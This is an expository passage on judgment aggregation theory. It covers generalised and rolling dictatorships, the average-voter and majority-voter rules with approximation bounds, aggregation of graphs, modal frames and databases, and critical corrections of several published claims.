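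The clause needs at most one literal per individual, so a rule for n people that preserves all clauses with at most n literals preserves every constraint. The construction also needs a separate letter for each issue. First-order constraints on databases, the subject of *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation*, may have no way to name a single entry, so the theorem can fail for them.

### With and without independence

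Arrow's theorem concerns a single constraint, transitivity, and assumes independence. Its conclusion is that the same person prevails in every profile. Grandi and Endriss assume no axioms but require the rule to preserve every constraint. They conclude only that the outcome in each profile is some individual's ballot, and that individual can differ from one profile to another.

This conclusion can be very weak. Majority voting on two issues with an odd number of voters preserves every constraint, so it must be a generalised dictatorship. This also follows directly, because the majorities that agree with the outcome on each issue share a member, whose ballot is the outcome. On the ballots 11, 10 and 01, the outcome is 11, the first person's ballot. If the third person switches to 00, the outcome is 10, the second person's ballot. The rule is anonymous, and nobody would ordinarily call it a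 dictatorship. With an even number of voters the direct argument fails, because ties can produce an outcome that is nobody's ballot.

With three or more issues, an independent rule that preserves every constraint is an ordinary dictatorship. The derivation again uses winning coalitions, where winning on an issue means that the group accepts it when exactly the coalition's members do. Each kind of constraint gives these coalitions one property:

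| The rule preserves | Consequence |
|---|---|
| pⱼ↔pₖ | A coalition that wins on one issue wins on all |
| pⱼ and ¬pⱼ | The coalition of everyone wins, and the empty one does not |
| pⱼ↔¬pₖ | Exactly one of a coalition and its complement wins |
| pⱼ→pₖ | A winning coalition still wins when it gains members |
| ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨¬p₃ | Any three winning coalitions have a member in common |

For the first row, let the members of a coalition accept both issues and everyone else reject both. The group must then give the two issues the same answer. The second row is unanimity, and the other three follow by the arguments in Guilbaud's proof.

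As in that proof, these properties leave one voter who belongs to every winning coalition and wins alone, so the group always gives that voter's answer. The result is Guilbaud's theorem, except that he assumed the rule uses the same procedure for every issue, and here that follows from the first row. With only two issues, the last row is missing, and the independent rules that preserve every constraint are exactly his majority rules "in the broad sense", such as the one with seven voters and seven winning trios.

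All the constraints in the table are conjunctions of clauses with at most three literals, so an independent rule that preserves those clauses preserves every constraint. Without independence, preserving those clauses is not enough. Consider a rule for four people that copies person 1 except on the profile (1000, 0100, 0010, 0001), where it returns 0000. A clause that 0000 violates contains only unnegated letters. If it has at most three, it omits some issue, and the person who accepts only that issue also violates it. The rule therefore preserves every clause with at most three literals, but it does not preserve p₁∨p₂∨p₃∨p₄.

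### Rolling dictatorships and the choice of questions

Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) had already described the same class of rules, which they called "rolling dictatorships", in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, a study of how the wording of a decision affects its result. They wanted rules whose outcome does not depend on which propositions a group treats as basic.

Their example adapts the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. Three committee members answer whether the parliament should move and whether the government should move. Their ballots are 11, 10 and 01, so the majority outcome is to move both. The second question could instead ask whether the two institutions should be in the same city, with each in either Bonn or Berlin. The same opinions then become 11, 10 and 00, and the majority outcome is 10, so the parliament moves and the government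 stays in Bonn. Each outcome is some member's ballot, as it must be with two issues and three voters, but it matches the first member's ballot under the first wording and the second member's under the second.

Cariani and colleagues prove that a rule unaffected by such rewording must be a rolling dictatorship if there are at least n+2 possible ballots for n voters. Suppose the outcome w is nobody's ballot. Then there is another string, x, that nobody submitted. We can choose new basic propositions that swap w and x and leave all other strings unchanged. No ballot changes, so the rule still returns w. But the old outcome is now written x, so the rewording has changed the group's decision.

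The converse fails, as majority voting in the Berlin example shows. Under the same condition on the number of ballots, the rules that pass the test are the *sectarian* ones. A sectarian rule groups voters who submitted identical ballots and copies the ballot of one group, chosen only by which voters are in each group. For instance, it may copy the most common ballot and break ties in favour of the group containing the voter who comes first in a fixed order. Cariani and colleagues also show that a sectarian rule is independent only if it is a dictatorship.

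### Good news or bad news?

Endriss asked his students whether the theorem on generalised dictatorships is a positive or a negative result. One reason to think it negative is that a group whose rule must preserve every possible constraint can never adopt a compromise that nobody proposed.

Mongin had used much the same fact as an objection to unanimity. A rule preserves a constraint if its outcome satisfies the constraint whenever every voter's judgments do, so preserving all constraints means respecting unanimous agreement on every compound proposition. The clause in the proof may be one the voters never considered, and each may satisfy it for a different reason. Cariani and colleagues faced the same objection, because their condition also implies unanimity on compound propositions. Critics such as Nehring thought that a "suitably gerrymandered disjunction" should not bind a group merely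 because everyone accepts it. Cariani and colleagues replied that this criticism assumes a set of logically independent basic propositions, and that nobody has shown that every decision has one. In the Berlin case, "the government moves" and "the two stay together" seem equally basic.

Grandi and Endriss call the generalised dictatorships "an attractive class". Applying such a rule does not require knowing the constraint, whereas a distance-based rule has to search through the rational ballots. This is an advantage for a software platform whose users set their own constraints, but only if voters submit rational ballots, since the rule could otherwise copy an irrational one. The class includes every ordinary dictatorship, so the theorem is good news only if the class also contains acceptable rules.

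### Copying the most representative voter

Endriss and Grandi proposed two such rules in 2013 in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*. The *average-voter rule* chooses the submitted ballot with the smallest total Hamming distance from all the ballots. The *majority-voter rule* chooses the submitted ballot closest to the majority outcome. They are, respectively, the distance-based rule and the Slater rule restricted to submitted ballots.

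Suppose 41 voters decide on three projects. Twenty submit 011, ten submit 101 and eleven submit 110. The majority outcome, 111, differs from every ballot in one place, so its total distance from the ballots is 41. If the budget excludes 111, the average-voter rule chooses 011, which differs from 21 ballots in two places, for a total distance of 42. The rule compares only the three distinct ballots submitted here, and with thirty issues it would still compare at most 41, out of more than a billion possible strings.

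The two rules can disagree sharply. In an example from Endriss, 21 voters submit three different ballots on six issues, and the majority rejects everything:

| Ballot | Voters | Distance from the majority outcome, 000000 | Total distance from all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100000 | 1 | 1 | 10×3 + 10×4 = 70 |
| 011000 | 10 | 2 | 1×3 + 10×5 = 53 |
| 000111 | 10 | 3 | 1×4 + 10×5 = 54 |

The majority-voter rule copies the lone voter and accepts a proposal that the other twenty reject. The average-voter rule chooses 011000, whose total distance from the voters is close to the majority outcome's 51. The rules differ because the majority outcome does not show how close each vote was. Issue 1 lost by 20 votes to 1, and the others by only 11 to 10.

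Another advantage of the average-voter rule is *reinforcement*. Suppose two groups of voters submit the same set of ballots, though in different numbers, and some ballots win in both groups. Reinforcement requires that exactly those ballots win when the groups vote together. The average-voter rule satisfies this because a ballot's total distance in the joint vote is the sum of its totals in the two groups. The majority-voter rule does not, as Endriss and Grandi show with two groups of twelve:

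| Ballot | Voters in group A | Voters in group B | Distance from A's majority (11110) | Distance from B's majority (11101) | Distance from the joint majority (11100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01110 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 01101 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10110 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10101 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only 11111 is among the closest ballots in both groups, but 11000 wins the joint vote. The majority-voter rule is somewhat faster to compute. Its running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of issues, while the average-voter rule takes longer by a factor of about log n because it works with vote counts instead of single digits. Both are fast enough for any ordinary election, so speed is a weak reason to prefer the majority-voter rule.

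### At most twice the smallest distance

Endriss and Grandi prove that the total distance under either rule is less than twice the smallest possible total, unless that smallest total is zero. A short proof uses the fact that if two ballots differ on an issue, any third string differs from at least one of them on that issue.

Let M be the majority outcome and T its total distance from the n ballots. No string has a smaller total, so T is at most the total of the best rational outcome, whatever the constraint. Let v be a voter whose ballot is closest to M, at distance d. The average distance from M is T/n, so d is at most T/n. If another voter's ballot is at distance e from M, its distance from v's ballot is at most d+e. Adding this up over the other n−1 voters, whose distances from M sum to T−d, shows that the total for v's ballot is at most

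(n−1)d + (T−d) = T + (n−2)d ≤ T + (n−2)T/n = 2T(1−1/n).

This proves the bound for the majority-voter rule. The average-voter rule picks the submitted ballot with the smallest total, so its total is never larger and the bound holds for it too. In the example with 21 voters, T is 51 and d is 1, so T + (n−2)d equals 70, which is the total for the lone voter's ballot.

No rule that copies a ballot can guarantee a factor smaller than 2 for groups of every size. Suppose each of five voters accepts a different one of five issues and rejects the rest. The string 00000 has a total distance of 5 from the ballots, but each ballot has a total of 8. With n voters and n issues, the totals are n and 2(n−1), and their ratio approaches 2 as n grows.

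If the number of issues m is fixed at two or more, the average-voter rule has a better guarantee, a factor of 2(m−1)/m. When T is less than n, some ballot equals M, and the rule returns M. Otherwise, let aⱼ be the number of voters in the minority on issue j, so that the aⱼ add up to T. The total distance, averaged over all the ballots, is the sum of 2aⱼ(n−aⱼ)/n, which equals 2T minus 2/n times the sum of the squares aⱼ². The sum of the squares is at least T²/m, so the average is at most 2T(1 − T/(nm)). Since T is at least n, this is at most 2T(1−1/m), and the best ballot's total distance is no greater than the average.

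In 2013 Endriss and Grandi stated this bound for both rules when there are at least as many voters as issues. Endriss (2014), in *Voting as Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, claimed it only for the average-voter rule. The correction was necessary because the majority-voter rule can exceed the bound. If one voter submits 100, ten submit 010 and ten submit 001, the majority outcome is 000. Its total distance from the ballots is 21, so a factor of 4/3 would allow at most 28. All three ballots are equally close to 000, so the majority-voter rule may copy the lone voter, whose total is 40. The average-voter rule selects a ballot with a total of 22.

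Other ways of choosing a voter have no such guarantee. If a dictator accepts every issue and the other n−1 voters reject every issue, the outcome's total distance from the ballots is n−1 times the smallest possible. Endriss finds that copying the most common ballot can be almost as bad. Suppose ten voters decide on 108 issues. Two of them accept the first eight issues and reject the other hundred. Each of the remaining eight rejects a different one of the first eight issues and accepts everything else. Only the first two submit identical ballots, so the rule copies their ballot, which gives a total distance of 808. The average-voter rule copies one of the eight, which gives a total of 216. The smallest possible total is 208.

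The bound also applies to rankings, where the average-voter rule chooses the submitted ranking closest to the others. Endriss and Grandi cite algorithms that approximate the Kemeny rule more closely, including a randomized one with a factor of 11/7 and another whose factor can be made as close to 1 as desired. They still see a use for their own rules in elections, because it is easier to explain to voters that the result is the most representative person's ranking.

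### What a group gives up

All generalised dictatorships satisfy unanimity and both neutrality axioms, since they preserve the constraints that characterise these axioms. With three or more issues, however, the only independent ones are ordinary dictatorships. In the example with 21 voters, the average-voter rule accepts issue 2. If the lone voter submits 100111 instead of 100000, the ballot 000111 wins with a total distance of 51 against 56 for 011000, and the group rejects issue 2 even though no voter has changed their answer to it.

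The lone voter, who opposes issue 2, could therefore block it by lying about issues 4, 5 and 6. The lie benefits this voter only if they care mostly about issues 2 and 3, because the new outcome differs from the honest ballot on four issues, while the old outcome differs on only three. Cariani and colleagues cite Dietrich's theorem that every rule without independence is open to some manipulation of this kind.

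The average-voter rule may also overrule a majority unnecessarily. If there is no constraint in that example, 000000 is an acceptable outcome, but the rule accepts two proposals that eleven of the 21 voters reject.

Ballots can also tie. If the members submit 110, 101 and 011, all three ballots have the same total, so the committee needs another way to choose one. Using a fixed order of ballots treats the members equally but favours some projects, while using a fixed order of members favours some members.

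When a rule measures distance between ballots, its outcome can depend on how the questions are worded. In the Berlin example, the average-voter rule gives the same results as the majority, so both institutions move under the first wording but only the parliament moves under the second. Cariani and colleagues prove that a measure of distance is immune to rewording only if it counts any two different ballots as equally far apart. Copying the most common ballot is immune for this reason, but it ignores how similar the other ballots are, which is why it did so badly with the 108 issues. For a committee that votes on separate projects, the average-voter rule seems the better choice, because the projects determine the questions. The Bonn committee had no natural list of questions, so whoever worded its second question could have decided where the government would sit.

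## Constraints on graphs and databases in modal and first-order logic, 2012 to 2019

The theorem that only generalised dictatorships preserve every constraint assumes that each issue has its own letter. This becomes clumsy when the issues are all of one kind. A ranking of ten options answers 45 pairwise questions, and transitivity takes two clauses for each of the 120 trios of options. In *first-order logic* a single sentence covers them all:

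∀x∀y∀z (xEy ∧ yEz → xEz).

Here E is a *relation*, which either holds or does not hold between two objects. For example, xEy could mean that x is better than y. The *quantifier* ∀x means "for every object x", and the quantifier ∃x means "there is an object x".

The objects and the relation form a *graph*, a set of points (*vertices*) with an arrow (*edge*) from x to y whenever xEy holds. Everyone submits a graph on the same vertices, and the group must combine these into one graph. Each possible edge is an issue, so a graph is still a ballot. But a constraint written as a sentence like the one above treats all vertices alike, so it cannot single out one edge.

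Endriss and Grandi presented this setting in *Graph Aggregation*, a 2012 workshop paper, and *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation* added a general impossibility theorem in 2014. Endriss and Grandi (2016) then combined and extended the two papers, again under the title *Graph Aggregation*. Besides rankings, their examples include clusterings, where an edge means that two data points belong together, and debates, where an edge means that one argument attacks another.

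### Groundedness and the easy cases

For graphs, Endriss and Grandi split the unanimity axiom for ballots into two axioms. *Unanimity* requires the group to accept every edge that all individuals accept, and *groundedness* requires it to accept only edges that at least one individual accepts. The other axioms, including independence and neutrality, carry over with edges as issues.

A single axiom is enough for a rule to preserve some properties of graphs. A unanimous rule preserves *reflexivity*, which requires a loop at every vertex, and a grounded rule preserves the absence of loops. A neutral rule preserves *symmetry*, because the edges x→y and y→x then have the same supporters. The majority rule preserves all of these properties. With an odd number of people, it also preserves *completeness*, which requires an edge between any two vertices. All these properties can be written as clauses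 with at most two literals.

Endriss and Grandi add *connectedness* to the majority rule's list. This property requires that if edges lead from x to both y and z, then an edge joins y and z in at least one direction. Here they are mistaken. Suppose three people accept all the loops and, in addition, these edges:

| | x→y | x→z | y→z | z→y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
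| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three graphs are connected in this sense, but the majority graph is not. The same paper's main theorem also implies that majority voting cannot preserve connectedness.

### Graph properties that force an oligarchy or a dictator

That theorem depends on three features that a property of graphs may have. For each feature, one may first have to fix the answers on some other edges.

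- A property is *contagious* if accepting an edge can force the acceptance of an adjoining one, in a pattern that repeats across the whole graph. Under transitivity, once y→z is in the graph, x→y forces x→z.
- It is *implicative* if there are three edges such that accepting the first two forces the third. It must also be possible to accept none of them, only the first, only the second, all three, or the first and third without the second.
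- It is *disjunctive* if there are two edges of which one must accept at least one, and may accept either without the other.

| Property | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negative transitivity (if xEy, then xEz or zEy) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Connectedness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes |
| Seriality (every vertex has an outgoing edge) | No | No | Yes |
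| Reflexivity, symmetry | No | No | No |

Suppose there are at least three vertices and a rule is unanimous, grounded and independent. If the rule preserves a property that is contagious and implicative, it is an oligarchy on all edges other than loops. If the property is also disjunctive, the rule is a dictatorship on those edges. The three features can come from several properties together, provided that the combinations of answers in the definitions remain possible.

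The proof uses winning coalitions again. By contagion, a coalition that wins on one edge wins on every edge, with an exception for loops. An implicative property ensures that the intersection of two winning coalitions wins, and that any coalition containing a winning coalition also wins. With transitivity, for instance, suppose everyone accepts x→y, a winning coalition C accepts y→z, and a larger coalition D containing C accepts x→z. The group accepts the first two edges and so must accept the third, which means that D wins. A disjunctive property ensures that either a coalition or its complement wins. Loops are an exception because contagion only connects edges between different vertices. Unanimity settles the loops if the graphs must be reflexive, and groundedness settles them if the graphs must have no loops, so the exception disappears in both cases.

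Requiring transitivity alone therefore leaves only oligarchies, while requiring connectedness alone leaves only dictatorships. Endriss and Grandi give sufficient conditions and don't try to find the weakest ones. They conjecture that the dictatorship theorem follows from Dokow and Holzman's, but think that proving it that way would be at least as technical and less instructive. Their three features are easier to check than total blockedness. In work on merging beliefs, Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann had escaped Arrow's theorem by replacing completeness with negative transitivity and weakening independence, and had stressed both changes. The table shows that the first change alone does not escape the theorem, because negative transitivity is also disjunctive.

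Some useful properties, such as *acyclicity*, have none of the three features. A graph is acyclic if no path leads back to its start, and this makes it clear which arguments in a debate to accept. Suppose a panel accepts an attack between two arguments exactly when a majority that includes the chair accepts it. The panel's graph is then part of the chair's graph, so it has no cycle if the chair's has none. This rule is unanimous, grounded and independent, but with five members it is not an oligarchy.

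### Arrow's theorem, ties and clusterings

A strict ranking is a transitive and complete graph without loops. Transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive. Groundedness follows from the other requirements, because if nobody ranks a above b, then everyone ranks b above a, so the group also ranks b above a and cannot rank a above b. Together, these properties give Arrow's theorem for strict rankings of three or more options.

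Endriss and Grandi also state the theorem for rankings with ties and identify their independence axiom with Arrow's, but the two axioms differ when ties are possible. An edge a→b then means that a is at least as good as b, and Arrow's axiom lets the group's comparison of a and b depend on individual judgments about both a→b and b→a. A rule that follows person 1's ranking and breaks person 1's ties by person 2's satisfies Arrow's axiom but violates Endriss and Grandi's. Suppose person 2 puts b above a. The group rejects a→b if person 1 ranks them equal and accepts it if person 1 puts a above b, although in both cases only person 1 accepts that edge. The rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which only requires the dictator to prevail when he has a strict preference. Concluding that the group copies one person's whole ranking requires Endriss and Grandi's stronger axiom.

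Endriss and Grandi's result on oligarchies is harder to apply to clusterings, which are reflexive, symmetric and transitive graphs. They derive Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem on classifications from it, and say that the extra requirement of symmetry makes no difference. However, an implicative property must allow the first and third edges without the second, a condition they added after 2014 because the oligarchy proof needs it. Clusterings don't allow this for the edges among x, y and z, because anyone who puts x with y and x with z has to put y with z.

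The theorem is still true, and a different profile repairs the proof. Suppose a winning coalition C puts x, y and z together, some other people D put only x and z together, and everyone else separates all three. The group puts x with y and y with z, so it must put x with z, which only the members of C and D support. Adding members to a winning coalition therefore keeps it winning here too.

Endriss and Grandi then exclude the useless clustering in which every point stands alone, and conclude that only dictatorships remain for three or more points. This is false for three points. If the issues are whether x belongs with y, y with z, and x with z, the remaining ballots are 100, 010, 001 and 111, the same as on the agenda {p, q, p↔q}, so three people can use the parity rule. The conclusion holds for four or more points, because a person can then keep x, y and z apart by pairing z with a fourth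 point, and the argument about overlaps relies on that ballot.

### Possible worlds and three levels of preservation

Modal logic offers another language for graphs. The vertices are *possible worlds*, and an edge from x to y can mean that in world x a person considers y possible. The formula ◇p is true at x if p is true at some world to which an edge leads from x, and □p is true at x if p is true at all such worlds. A *valuation* fixes the worlds at which each letter is true. It is the same for everyone, since people submit only edges. (In other work, the modal formulas are themselves the propositions on which people vote.)

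Take the formula p → ◇p: if p is true, the person considers it possible. This holds at every world under every valuation exactly when the graph is reflexive. Endriss and Grandi distinguish three senses in which a rule might preserve such a formula:

- At the *frame* level, if the formula holds at every world under every valuation in each individual graph, it does so in the group's graph.
- At the *model* level, this must be true for each valuation separately. If the formula holds at every world in each individual graph under that valuation, it holds at every world in the group's graph.
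- At the *world* level, it must be true for each valuation and each world separately.

A rule that preserves a formula at the world level also does so at the model level, and from there at the frame level. With two worlds, x and y, the formula p → ◇p separates all three:

| Rule | Frame | Model | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the edges that everyone accepts | Yes | No | No |
| Accept all four edges, but none if everyone submits only x→y | Yes | Yes | No |
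| Copy person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first rule is unanimous, so it preserves reflexivity. But suppose p is true in both worlds, x and y, and that in each world person 1 considers only y possible and person 2 considers only x possible. Each person then considers p possible in both worlds. Their graphs have no edge in common, so the group considers nothing possible, and the formula fails.

The second rule is a variation on one of Endriss and Grandi's. When it accepts all four edges, the formula holds at both worlds. When everyone submits only x→y, nobody considers any world possible at y, so the formula can hold at both worlds only if p is false at y and therefore also at x. In that case it also holds in the group's empty graph. But if p is true at both worlds, the formula holds at x in everyone's graph and fails there in the group's.

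Positive results at the world level depend on a formula's form when it is written so that "not" applies only to propositional letters. If such a formula contains no ◇, deleting edges never makes it false, so it is preserved by every rule whose outcome is always contained in some individual's graph, such as an oligarchy. If the formula contains no □, adding edges never makes it false, so the rule that accepts every edge with at least one supporter preserves it.

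Constraints on debates often combine both kinds. If edges lead from each argument to its attackers, saying that an accepted argument has only rejected attackers requires □, and saying that a rejected argument has at least one accepted attacker requires ◇. When a constraint combines the two, generalised dictatorships are the only rules that these results guarantee will preserve it. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, used axioms to reach the similarly negative conclusion that only dictatorships preserve the most demanding properties of this kind.

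Generalised dictatorships preserve every modal formula at every level, but other rules do too. Endriss and Grandi give the example of a rule that swaps a graph with a loop at each of two worlds for one with an edge in each direction between them. The two graphs satisfy the same modal formulas when p is true at both worlds. But if p is true at only one world, x, then ◇p is true at x in the first graph and false there in the second, so the example covers only the first valuation.

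The following example works for all valuations. Suppose person 1 submits only the loop at x and person 2 only the loop at y. Let the group accept both loops in this profile and copy person 1 in every other. The outcome in this profile is neither person's graph. But whether a modal formula holds at a world depends only on the worlds reachable from it, so the outcome satisfies the same formulas at x as person 1's graph and the same formulas at y as person 2's. Every formula that holds at a world for both people therefore holds there for the group.

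### From graphs to databases

*Aggregating Relational Structures* (2019) considers a relation with three or more places, where a graph has one relation with two. It gives conditions under which the outcome must be a filtered product or an ultraproduct of the individual structures. For a finite group of individuals, the ultraproduct is a dictatorship.

Belardinelli and Grandi (2018), in *Database Aggregation*, allow any finite number of relations, each with any number of places. Each relation is a table whose rows list objects that stand in the relation. Every person or office submits a database, and each possible row of a table is an issue. Quantifiers range only over the objects that occur in the database, as is usual in database theory.

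They define independence in the usual way, with rows as issues, but then say that dictatorships and oligarchies violate it. Both satisfy it, because whether they accept a row depends only on who supports it. A dictatorship accepts a row exactly when the dictator does, and an oligarchy accepts it exactly when all the oligarchs do. The revised paper, *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation*, lists both among the independent rules. It also says that oligarchies satisfy the counterpart of domain-neutrality, which is false for any oligarchy with two or more members. If some oligarchs accept only one row and the rest accept only a different one, the group rejects both rows.

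### Facts about named objects

For ballots, Grandi and Endriss proved that an aggregation rule preserves all literals exactly when it satisfies unanimity. In a database, a positive literal is a statement such as Staff(Ann), which is true if the staff table contains a row for Ann, and a negative literal denies such a statement. *Constants*, such as "Ann", name particular objects.

If every database contains the row for Ann, unanimity puts it in the group's database, so the positive literal is preserved. Unanimity in the narrow sense does not protect the negative literal ¬Staff(Bob). A rule that always adds Bob to the group's staff list is unanimous, yet it makes the literal false even when nobody lists him. Groundedness excludes such rules. Belardinelli and Grandi prove that a rule with both properties preserves all literals, and that the converse holds if every object has a name. Groundedness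 is only the half of the propositional unanimity axiom that their definition of unanimity leaves out, although they take the need for two axioms as a sign that even simple results do not carry over directly from propositional logic.

The condition about names matters. If the language has a name for Ann but none for Bob, a rule that deletes Bob's row from every database can preserve every literal, but it is not unanimous.

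The 2018 paper also presents a first-order version of the theorem on issue-neutrality. Its constraints have the form "every row of one table is present exactly when every row of another is". The proof is flawed because such a sentence does not follow from the fact that two particular rows have the same supporters. The theorem also fails for a database with a single one-column table. Every object in the database is then in the table, so the sentence is always true and every rule preserves it, including rules that are not issue-neutral. One such rule keeps Ann and drops Bob when everyone lists both. The 2019 paper omits the theorem.

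### Renamed databases

Copying one individual's database still preserves every constraint. Belardinelli and Grandi show that in first-order logic without constants, other rules do too. For example, a rule can copy person 1's database but swap Ann and Bob wherever they occur. If person 1's database lists a salary of 3,000 for Ann and 2,500 for Bob, the group's lists 2,500 for Ann and 3,000 for Bob. The swap doesn't affect the truth of sentences without names, such as "everyone has a salary" or "exactly one person earns the most", but the outcome may not match any individual's database.

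A rule preserves every constant-free sentence exactly when its outcome is always a copy of some individual's database, possibly with the objects renamed. Such a copy satisfies the same constant-free sentences as the original, so these rules preserve them all. For the converse, a single constant-free sentence can describe a finite database completely except for the identity of its objects, by stating how many there are and which rows connect them. If the descriptions of all the individual databases are joined with "or", every individual database satisfies the resulting sentence. A rule that preserves this sentence must therefore produce an outcome with the same structure as one of those databases.

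Exchanging Ann and Bob in every database is absurd because it violates unanimity, but this larger class also contains sensible compromises. Suppose one person shortlists Ann and Bob, another shortlists Carl and Dina, and the group picks Ann and Carl. Nobody submitted that list, but it satisfies every constant-free sentence that is true of both lists, such as "exactly two candidates are on the list". The clause "Bob or Dina is on the list", which uses names, is true of both individual lists but false of the group's. If every object has a name, one can always build such a clause, and the original theorem holds again.

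### Keys and references

Databases in practice come with a few standard constraints. A *key* requires that certain columns determine the rest of the row, as when every employee has only one salary:

∀e∀s∀t (Pay(e, s) ∧ Pay(e, t) → s = t).

A *reference* requires that an entry in one table have a matching row in another, as when every order has a customer record:

∀o∀c (Order(o, c) → ∃a Customer(c, a)).

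Suppose three branches of a firm merge their records:

| | Salary | Order | Customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | Ann, 3,000 | No. 17, Kim | Kim, Oslo |
| Branch 2 | Ann, 3,000 | No. 17, Kim | Kim, Bergen |
| Branch 3 | Ann, 3,200 | No. 17, Kim | Kim, Narvik |
| Union | Ann, 3,000; Ann, 3,200 | No. 17, Kim | Kim, Oslo; Kim, Bergen; Kim, Narvik |
| Majority | Ann, 3,000 | No. 17, Kim | None |
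| Intersection | None | No. 17, Kim | None |

The union, which keeps every row that any branch has, satisfies the reference but violates the key because it gives Ann two salaries. The majority rule and the intersection, which keeps only the rows that all branches have, satisfy the key but violate the reference because they leave Kim's order without a customer record.

Belardinelli and Grandi give general conditions for quota rules that use one quota per table. Such a rule preserves a key exactly when the quota is more than half the number of people, because nobody can support two conflicting rows and so both cannot reach the quota. They also find that the table a reference points to must have a quota of 1, because everyone who records the order may record a different address. A higher quota would also work if the customer table contained only names. Everyone with Kim's order would then have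 the same row for Kim, so the majority rule and the intersection would both preserve the reference.

In most databases a reference points to a key, so each customer also has only one record. The reference requires the customer table to have a quota of 1, while the key requires a quota above n/2. With two or more people, no quota meets both requirements, so a quota rule of this kind can guarantee both constraints only if it never accepts an order.

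Copying one branch's whole database avoids this problem. The average-voter rule compares the branches by the number of rows on which they differ. Branches 1 and 2 each have a total distance of 6 and branch 3 has 8, so the firm adopts the records of branch 1 or branch 2. Belardinelli and Grandi also define a version that chooses the best submitted table separately for each relation. That version loses the guarantee, since the firm could take its orders from one branch and its customer records from another.

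A third common constraint restricts a column to a list of admissible values, such as the names of existing departments. A grounded rule accepts only entries found in at least one input database, so it preserves this constraint if it also keeps the whole list. Unanimity ensures that it does when every input database has the same list.

### Asking questions of the merged database

People mostly use databases to answer queries. A *query* is a formula with free variables, and its answer is the set of objects that make it true. With several databases, one can merge them and then run the query, or run the query on each and merge the answers. If both methods gave the same result, one could use whichever was faster.

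The two routes often give different answers. In the example above, each branch's database shows that Kim has a customer record, but the intersection of the databases does not, because the addresses differ. Belardinelli and Grandi prove that the two routes agree for the union if the query uses only "or" and "there is". They can disagree if the query also contains "and". If one office's database records only that Kim placed an order and another's records only that Kim is in debt, neither shows a customer who placed an order and is in debt, but their union does.

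They also prove two one-sided results. If a rule is grounded and the query uses only "or" and "there is", every answer from the merged database is also an answer from at least one source. If the rule is intersection and the query uses only "and" and "for every", every answer shared by all sources is also an answer from the merged database.

The 2019 paper extends the second of these results to all unanimous rules, but the extension is false. A counterexample is the query that asks who chairs a group in which everyone knows everyone. One database contains Ann and Bob, and another contains Ann and Carl. In each, Ann is the chair and everyone knows everyone, including themselves, so the query returns "Ann" on both. The union is a unanimous rule, but in the merged database Bob does not know Carl, so the query has no answer.

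Two further claims in that paper fail. One is that the two routes agree for queries built with "and", "or" and "there is" when rows are merged by keeping the entries on which all sources agree and leaving the others blank. Suppose one source lists Kim only as a customer and the other only as a supplier. A query for everyone who is a customer or a supplier returns Kim from both sources, but the merged database has no rows, because neither table has a row in both sources.

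The other claim concerns the rule that picks the most representative table for each relation. According to the paper, for every first-order query, any answer from the merged database belongs to the most representative of the individual answers. The contract case with three judges is a counterexample. One table lists the defendants who had a valid contract, and another lists those who broke one. Two judges list the defendant in each table, so both merged tables do too, and a query for defendants who meet both conditions returns the defendant. When the query is run on each judge's own tables, only judge 1's return the defendant, so the most representative answer is empty. Choosing whether to merge before or after the query is the same here as choosing whether a court should vote on the premises or on the verdict.

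## Judgments in modal, many-valued and non-classical logics, 2004 to 2026

In the contract case, the word "and" connects the questions, but many disagreements are about an "if". Dietrich (2004), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, considers a country whose citizens disagree about three propositions: the birth rate is too low for long-term economic stability (a), the country needs more immigration (b), and if a, then b (a→b). Three camps of equal size submit the ballots 111, 100 and 010, in the order a, a→b, b, so the majority outcome is the inconsistent 110, as it was for the climate experts.

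Classical logic treats "if a then b" as ¬a∨b, the *material conditional*. Anyone who thinks the birth rate is high enough, and so denies a, must then accept a→b, whatever they believe about immigration. Likewise, "if this is the 15th century, people drive cars" is true because this is not the 15th century. Dietrich prefers conditionals that concern other possible worlds. A *strict* conditional is true when b holds in every possible world where a holds, and a *subjunctive* conditional is true when b holds in every such world that is similar to the actual one. On both readings, someone who denies a may accept or reject a→b.

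The choice of conditional affects which ballots are rational. The material conditional allows four, 111, 100, 011 and 010, whereas the other two allow every ballot except 110. Majority voting fails in both cases, but more of the other quota rules work with the larger set. Its only constraint is the clause ¬a∨¬(a→b)∨b, so the quotas for a and a→b must add up to at least n plus the quota for b. For example, a hundred people could require 75 votes for each of a and a→b, and 50 for b. If a and a→b both pass, at least 50 people accept both and therefore accept b, so b passes too. The material conditional adds the clauses a∨(a→b) and ¬b∨(a→b). Apart from quotas that fix an outcome regardless of the votes, the only ones that then work are unanimity for a and a single vote for each of the others.

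### What a logic needs for the impossibility theorems

Dietrich's paper, which a journal published in 2007, replaces classical logic with any language that has a negation and a relation of entailment. Three conditions are enough for many of the proofs:

- Every proposition entails itself.
- Adding premises never destroys an entailment (*monotonicity*).
- The empty set is consistent, and every consistent set can grow into a consistent set that contains each proposition or its negation.

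The proofs build profiles by fixing a few of each person's answers, and the third condition guarantees that some rational ballot contains those answers. Monotonicity ensures that an outcome is inconsistent if any part of it is. Theorems about deductive closure may also require that A entails p whenever A and ¬p are inconsistent together, and those about infinite agendas may require that every entailment needs only finitely many premises.

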